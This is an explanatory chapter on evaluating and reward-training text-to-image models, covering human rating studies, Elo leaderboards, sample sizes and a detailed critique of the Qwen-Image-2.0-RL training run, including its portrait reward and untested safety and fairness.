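Most of the goals concern what people want, so a comparison by people is the strongest evidence if the study is well designed. The EPIC study is a good template. For each of the 200 DrawBench prompts, Mun and colleagues paired EPIC's image with the image from each of four other methods, giving 800 pairs. Twenty-five volunteers together supplied three ratings per pair. They saw the images in random positions, labeled only "Image A" and "Image B", and could declare a tie.

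The volunteers first answered "Without considering prompt alignment, which image has better overall visual quality?" They then saw the prompt and chose the image that satisfied it better. With a single question about which image is "better", each rater would have to decide how to weigh visual quality against fidelity to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues needed only the fidelity answers, but they also asked about quality because giving raters a separate place to report a malformed object helps keep it from affecting their fidelity answers. The separation is imperfect, since people still favour attractive faces when asked about fidelity.

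Raters agree more often on factual questions about an image than on which image they prefer. In the GenEval study, all three annotators gave the same verdict on 85.1% of images, while ImageReward's annotators agreed on their preference in only about two-thirds of pairs. Agreement also depends on how often raters answer "yes". Three raters who each approved 90% of images at random would be unanimous 73% of the time, so a study of strong generators should report the share of approved images alongside agreement.

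### Elo ratings

Public leaderboards collect such votes from anyone. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes the procedure at the testing company Artificial Analysis: the site gives one prompt to two randomly chosen models, and visitors pick the image that reflects it better. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A model with a lead of $d$ points should win with probability

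$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} .$$

Elo ratings use the same Bradley-Terry model, with about 174 Elo points for each unit of the earlier score. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain over the previous version, which corresponds to a 61% win rate against it.

A small lead on a leaderboard often doesn't show that one model is better. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in a snapshot with models up to September 2026, the two versions of GPT Image 2.5 scored 1195 and 1189, each ±9. This gap corresponds to a 51% win rate for the higher-scoring version and is well within the combined uncertainty of about ±13. GPT Image 2 scored 1171, 24 points behind the leader. That difference is probably real, but it corresponds to only a 53% win rate for the leader.

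Ratings are comparable only within one leaderboard at one time. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 2 had 1339 points, 168 more than in a later one. The drop doesn't measure a change in its images, because a rating depends on the scale and on the other models in the pool. Another site, Arena, uses its own scale. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image ranking in late November with 1296 points, which placed it only 11th.

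Votes and strict tests also measure different things. Scores on *GenOlympiad* correlate strongly with three vote-based rankings, but Nano Banana Pro scores highest among the image generators on the test and ranks near the middle with voters.

### How many comparisons

Suppose people truly prefer the trained model in a share $p$ of comparisons, and a developer wants to tell this from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting the difference, the required number is

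$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2} .$$

For $p = 0.55$, the numerator is $(0.98+0.418)^2 \approx 1.95$ and the denominator is 0.0025, so the study needs about 780 comparisons. It needs about 190 for $p = 0.60$ and about 4,900 for $p = 0.52$.

These ratings must be independent. Three ratings of the same pair carry less information than one rating each of three different pairs. If each pair gets three ratings and their correlation is 0.3, the developer needs $1+2\times0.3 = 1.6$ times as many, or about 1,250 ratings on some 420 pairs. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on more prompts than on more raters per prompt. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, as Mun and colleagues did.

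The study collected 600 ratings on 200 prompts for each comparison, giving a margin of error of about 4 points. People preferred EPIC to a single image from the unmodified generator 51.3% of the time for quality and 54.1% for fidelity, counting ties as half. Neither result was significant after correcting for comparisons with four rivals. A study of this size would often fail to detect a true preference of 54%, so this doesn't prove that the methods are equal.

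Automatic scores have sampling error too. With one image per GenEval2 prompt, Li and colleagues estimated the noise at about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. A difference between two such runs is convincing only if it exceeds about 3.6 points for Stable Diffusion or 6.7 for FLUX. Averaging four images per prompt halves these thresholds.

### A minimum report

EPIC also shows how far one average can mislead. The table compares it with a single image from the same generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B.

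| Measure | Single image | EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval2, geometric mean (%) | 34.2 | 71.5 |
| GenEval2, counting (%) | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| GenEval2, position (%) | 75.1 | 81.1 |
| GenEval2, verbs (%) | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| ImageReward on DrawBench | 1.206 | 1.038 |
| HPSv3 on DrawBench | 11.01 | 10.61 |

The headline score doubled, mostly because of counting. Verbs hardly improved, and both preference scores fell on the more varied prompts, where people saw no clear difference. Someone who makes inventories of objects should use the method, while an illustrator might gain nothing from it. The same can happen with a trained model, so a report on one should contain at least the following:

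- A separate result for each goal, and for each skill within fidelity. *EvalGIM* (2024), an open software library for evaluation, plots consistency with the prompt, diversity and realism against one another, which makes a trade-off visible.
- Results on ordinary prompts as well as on those the training targeted, broken down by subject, since safety tuning can damage a subject such as food without much effect on the average.
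- Diversity across noise seeds.
- The rate of unsafe images, with the detector, the prompts and the number of images.
- The mix of people shown when the prompt leaves their appearance open.
- At least four images per prompt, with intervals, and more than one training run if the budget allows. Extra images don't reveal whether a second run with the same settings would turn out as well.
- The base model with best-of-n selection, including the time per image. Picking from 32 images raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B from 85.0% to 96.4% on GenEval without any training, so a trained model's 95% on that benchmark isn't evidence that training beats selection.

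## A complete run: Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

In June 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published a report on how they used rewards to train Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, a production model that generates images from text and edits existing ones. They trained one copy of the base model for each task and then combined the two into a single model. They describe practical choices that papers about a single method tend to skip, such as which prompts to train on, but they often support these choices with sample images instead of measurements.

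### The model before reward training

The run starts from Qwen-Image-2.0, a flow-matching model. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of ordinary training: 700,000 steps at low resolution, 250,000 steps at resolutions up to 2,048 pixels, and 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on strictly filtered, hand-picked images. Filters had already removed unsuitable pictures and image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity, and the images had detailed captions. Reward training comes after all this, so its gains add to those from better data.

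The team chooses a fix for each failure based on its cause. If the training data has too few examples of something, the team adds more. If the model can draw what the user wants but misinterprets the request, the team improves a separate language model that rewrites prompts. It uses reinforcement learning for failures that a change in the rewards could correct.

### Five rewards

Most of the rewards come from Qwen vision-language models, which the team fine-tuned on human ratings because ratings had worked better than comparisons.

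| Task | Reward | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Fidelity to the prompt | The right objects and numbers first, then attributes, positions and actions |
| Generation | Aesthetics | Balanced composition, realistic light, fine texture |
| Generation | Portrait | An attractive face, realistic skin and hair, correct anatomy |
| Editing | Instruction-following | The main change carried out, then minor requests, in a coherent picture |
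| Editing | Facial identity | A face that a separate network encodes much like the original |

An image with the wrong objects gets a low fidelity score no matter how well it meets the other criteria. The facial identity reward uses a separate network because the vision-language model missed small changes to a person's face. Zhao and colleagues also list a reward for leaving the parts of a picture outside the edit unchanged.

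To combine $K$ rewards, the team normalises each one within the group of images made for a prompt and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i,c)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k} ,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. A reward with a wide numerical range therefore can't dominate the others.

The weights depend on the kind of prompt. The portrait reward gets more weight for portrait prompts, and fidelity gets more weight for prompts that involve lettering. Xu, Gao and colleagues don't publish their weights, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a poster has beautiful light but a misspelled word, and scores one standard deviation above its group for aesthetics and one below for fidelity. With weights of 0.7 for fidelity and 0.3 for aesthetics, its advantage is −0.4, and training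 makes such posters rarer. With the weights reversed, the advantage is +0.4, and training makes them more common.

### Choosing the prompts

Before training, the base model generates a group of images for every candidate prompt. The team scores them with the combined reward and keeps the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest score exceeds a threshold. The team would probably drop a prompt whose images scored 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.2, a gap of 0.2, but keep one whose images scored 1.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 4.4, a gap of 2.6.

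The filter removes prompts whose images all get the same score, since every advantage would then be zero. It also removes prompts whose images get scores so close together that the differences may only reflect errors in the reward model.

The filter also removes prompts on which the base model always fails. This may do little harm if easier prompts of the same kind remain, since Zhang and Liu found that successes on some position prompts helped the model with others it had never solved. But if the base model fails at an entire skill, the filter could remove every prompt that requires it. Xu, Gao and colleagues write that filtering made training much more efficient, but they give no figures.

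In *Lens*, the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) instead chose prompts to cover a wide range of subjects. The team trained a 3.8-billion-parameter generator on 8,406 prompts, called Lens-RL-8K. To create them, it divided ten categories, such as people, food, events and graphic design, into thousands of specific items. GPT-4.1 then wrote a prompt for each item, adding details such as colours, numbers or positions. It also wrote about ten yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged the images against them.

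To test whether variety matters, the team trained with DiffusionNFT for 180 steps on the full set and on parts of it.

| Training prompts | GenEval | Text rendering (CVTG) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the set | 0.916 | |
| Half of the set | 0.920 | |
| Full set without text prompts | | 0.832 |
| Full set | 0.930 | 0.869 |

Each run used 48 prompts per step, or 8,640 in total, so a run on the full set used each prompt about once and a run on a quarter of the set used each about four times. The runs therefore had the same amount of training and differed only in the variety of prompts.

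The effect on GenEval is small. The full set leads the quarter by 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points for a difference between two such scores with the benchmark's usual four images per prompt. Rewriting the prompts mattered far more. The final model scored 0.843 without it and reached 0.930 only when GPT-5.5 rewrote each GenEval prompt. The instructions for GPT-5.5 describe how GenEval's detector works and call for large, separate objects on plain backgrounds.

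The text-rendering result is clearer, but it concerns coverage more than variety. A model whose reward training includes no text rendering ends up worse at it than one whose training does. Lens-RL-8K also has a coverage gap, because the instructions for writing its prompts required a photographic style and excluded cartoons, watercolours and other stylised pictures.

Neither team tried the other's approach, but the two can be combined. A developer can first make sure that every kind of request is represented, including artistic styles, and then apply the reward-gap filter within each category so that it can't remove a whole category.

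### Guidance and noise levels

Reward training can use classifier-free guidance when the model generates images for scoring, when the loss updates the model, or both. Of the earlier methods, Flow-GRPO uses guidance at both steps and DiffusionNFT at neither, according to Zhao and colleagues. Xu, Gao and colleagues tried three combinations.

| Guidance in sampling | Guidance in the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
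| Yes | Yes | Training became unstable and the images collapsed |
| No | No | The reward rose, but the model lost artistic styles and world knowledge, including the faces of celebrities |
| Yes | No | Training stayed stable and the model kept its abilities |

The paper's explanation for the second result is that, without guidance, the base model doesn't fully express what it learned in pretraining. Guided samples also have a more coherent structure, so their scores are more reliable. With guidance left out of the loss, training doesn't have to adjust the prompted and unprompted predictions together, which also saves compute.

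The second result shows the risk of relying on the reward, which kept improving while the model forgot things. Choi and colleagues also trained without guidance, but their GenEval scores couldn't have revealed such a loss, because GenEval has no prompts that request a painting style or a famous person.

The evidence for all three results is a set of sample images for four prompts. The collapse can't be universal, since Flow-GRPO trained successfully with guidance in both places. The winning combination may also have a drawback. The team's sampler is deterministic, which rules out the original Flow-GRPO loss and suggests that they used DiffusionNFT's. Luo found that with losses of this kind, guided samples can push the model in a direction unrelated to the reward. The sample images show no such damage, but ruling it out would require measurements.

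Sampling takes 40 steps, and training on all 40 noise levels led to reward hacking within a few iterations. The team slowed the hacking by training on only some of the levels, mostly the noisy ones that determine the layout.

### Two teachers and one student

After reward training, the team had one model for generation and one for editing, and each risked getting worse at the other's task. The last stage, called on-policy distillation, uses both as teachers for a single student, which starts as a copy of the base model. Training repeats these steps:

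1. The student generates an image for a prompt or an editing request, without guidance, and the program saves the noisy image at every step.
2. The program loads the teacher for that task. The teacher predicts, with guidance, the velocity at each saved noisy image.
3. Training moves the student's velocities toward the teacher's.

The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\|^2\Big] ,$$

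where the $x_{t_n}$ come from the student's own sampling. If the student practised only on the teacher's noisy images, it would never meet the ones that its own mistakes lead to. Here the teacher shows it how to continue from exactly those.

Xu, Gao and colleagues also derive the loss from a bound on the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far one would have to move the student's images, on average, to turn them into the teacher's:

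$$W_2 \le \Big(\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{teacher}}\|^2\,dt\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\Big) .$$

The number $L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between two nearby noisy images. The second factor accounts for how much an early error can grow during the remaining steps. If $L_t$ were 3 throughout, this factor would be $e^3$, or about 20. The bound therefore guarantees that a student that matches the teacher's velocities perfectly also matches its images perfectly, but it gives only a weak guarantee when the velocities are close but not identical.

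The student learns the teachers' guided velocities directly, so it no longer needs guidance and runs the network once per step instead of twice. This stage uses no reward models, so the student can't learn new ways to exploit them, although it can copy any its teachers had learned.

The team also tried the obvious alternative of training one model on both tasks and all the rewards at once. They found that this model improved on the base model, but that the distilled student had sharper details, followed prompts more closely and preserved faces better in editing. The only evidence for this comparison is again sample images.

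### What improved

The team measured generation on *Qwen-Image-Bench*, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed with professional artists. Its 1,000 prompts are based on creative work such as posters, comics and game design. A judge built on a Qwen model gives each image up to 56 separate marks, each of which is 0 for a visible defect, 60 for an acceptable result or 100 for an excellent one. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the gap between the best and worst scores among the 18 models that Li, Hu and colleagues tested.

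| Area | Base model | After training | Gain | Share of the range among 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 | 21% |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 | 9% |
| Fidelity to the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 | 9% |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 | 30% |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 | 22% |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 | 16% |

Every area improved, but the two that match a reward most directly, aesthetics and prompt fidelity, improved least. Creative generation had a large gain, which may be partly because it includes lettering accuracy, which the fidelity reward also covers.

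The benchmark isn't independent of the model. Several people worked on both, and the judge comes from the same family as the reward models. However, the judge learned from more than 130,000 images marked by art-school graduates, and its ranking of the 18 models correlates at 0.92 with that of human experts. It still made some sizeable errors, ranking FLUX 2 Max ninth when the experts ranked it thirteenth, and Qwen Image 2512 twelfth when they ranked it eighth.

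Public votes are better evidence because the voters don't know which model made which image. Reward training raised the model's rating from 1115 to 1193 in the text-to-image arena, with gains in all eight categories, and from 1256 to 1349 for editing. These leads of 78 and 93 points correspond to expected win rates of about 61% and 63% against the base model. The improvement is clear, but voters would still be expected to prefer the base model's image in nearly four comparisons out of ten. According to *Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro is #5 overall in the Text-to-Image Arena*, a post by the arena's operators, the model's successor scored 1263, 72 points more than Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro.

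### Safety and the depiction of people

This run rewarded aesthetics and fidelity to the prompt, two of the four goals that researchers have set for image generators. It had no reward for safety or fair depiction of people, and Xu, Gao and colleagues report no separate test of either. They also don't report how much images for the same prompt differ, so a loss of variety could have gone unnoticed.

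Qwen-Image-Bench rates safety and fairness, but all 18 models score close to 60 on both, the value for "no visible defect". Li, Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers everywhere now train their models to produce safe and fair images. A simpler explanation is that requests for posters and game scenes rarely lead to unsafe images. Even with different requests, the fairness score couldn't detect an imbalance across images, because the judge evaluates one image at a time.

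The portrait reward makes this gap more serious. Other preference models favour attractive faces as a side effect of their training data, but this one does so by design. Its annotators rated facial attractiveness, and Xu, Gao and colleagues write that the rubric captures "the standards of human beauty", but they don't say whose standards these are.

The portrait reward has the most influence when the prompt doesn't specify a person's looks. A plain face and a beautiful one fit the prompt "a nurse at work" equally well, so the fidelity reward can't distinguish them, and the portrait reward scores the beautiful one higher. If the prompt asks for a weathered old fisherman, the two rewards can conflict, and the result depends on their unpublished weights. In the experiments by Mannering and colleagues, training on rewards that favour attractive faces also made the generated people younger and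 more often female. It is unknown whether that happened here, and arena votes wouldn't reveal it because voters are likely to share the preference.

The same reward also penalises wrong finger counts and distorted features, as almost every user would want. The best of the 18 models scored only 20.9 for anatomy on Qwen-Image-Bench, which means the judge found a defect in at least 65% of the relevant images. But a single score for anatomy and beauty can't correct hands without also making faces prettier. A developer who copies this pipeline should score the two separately and reward attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it.
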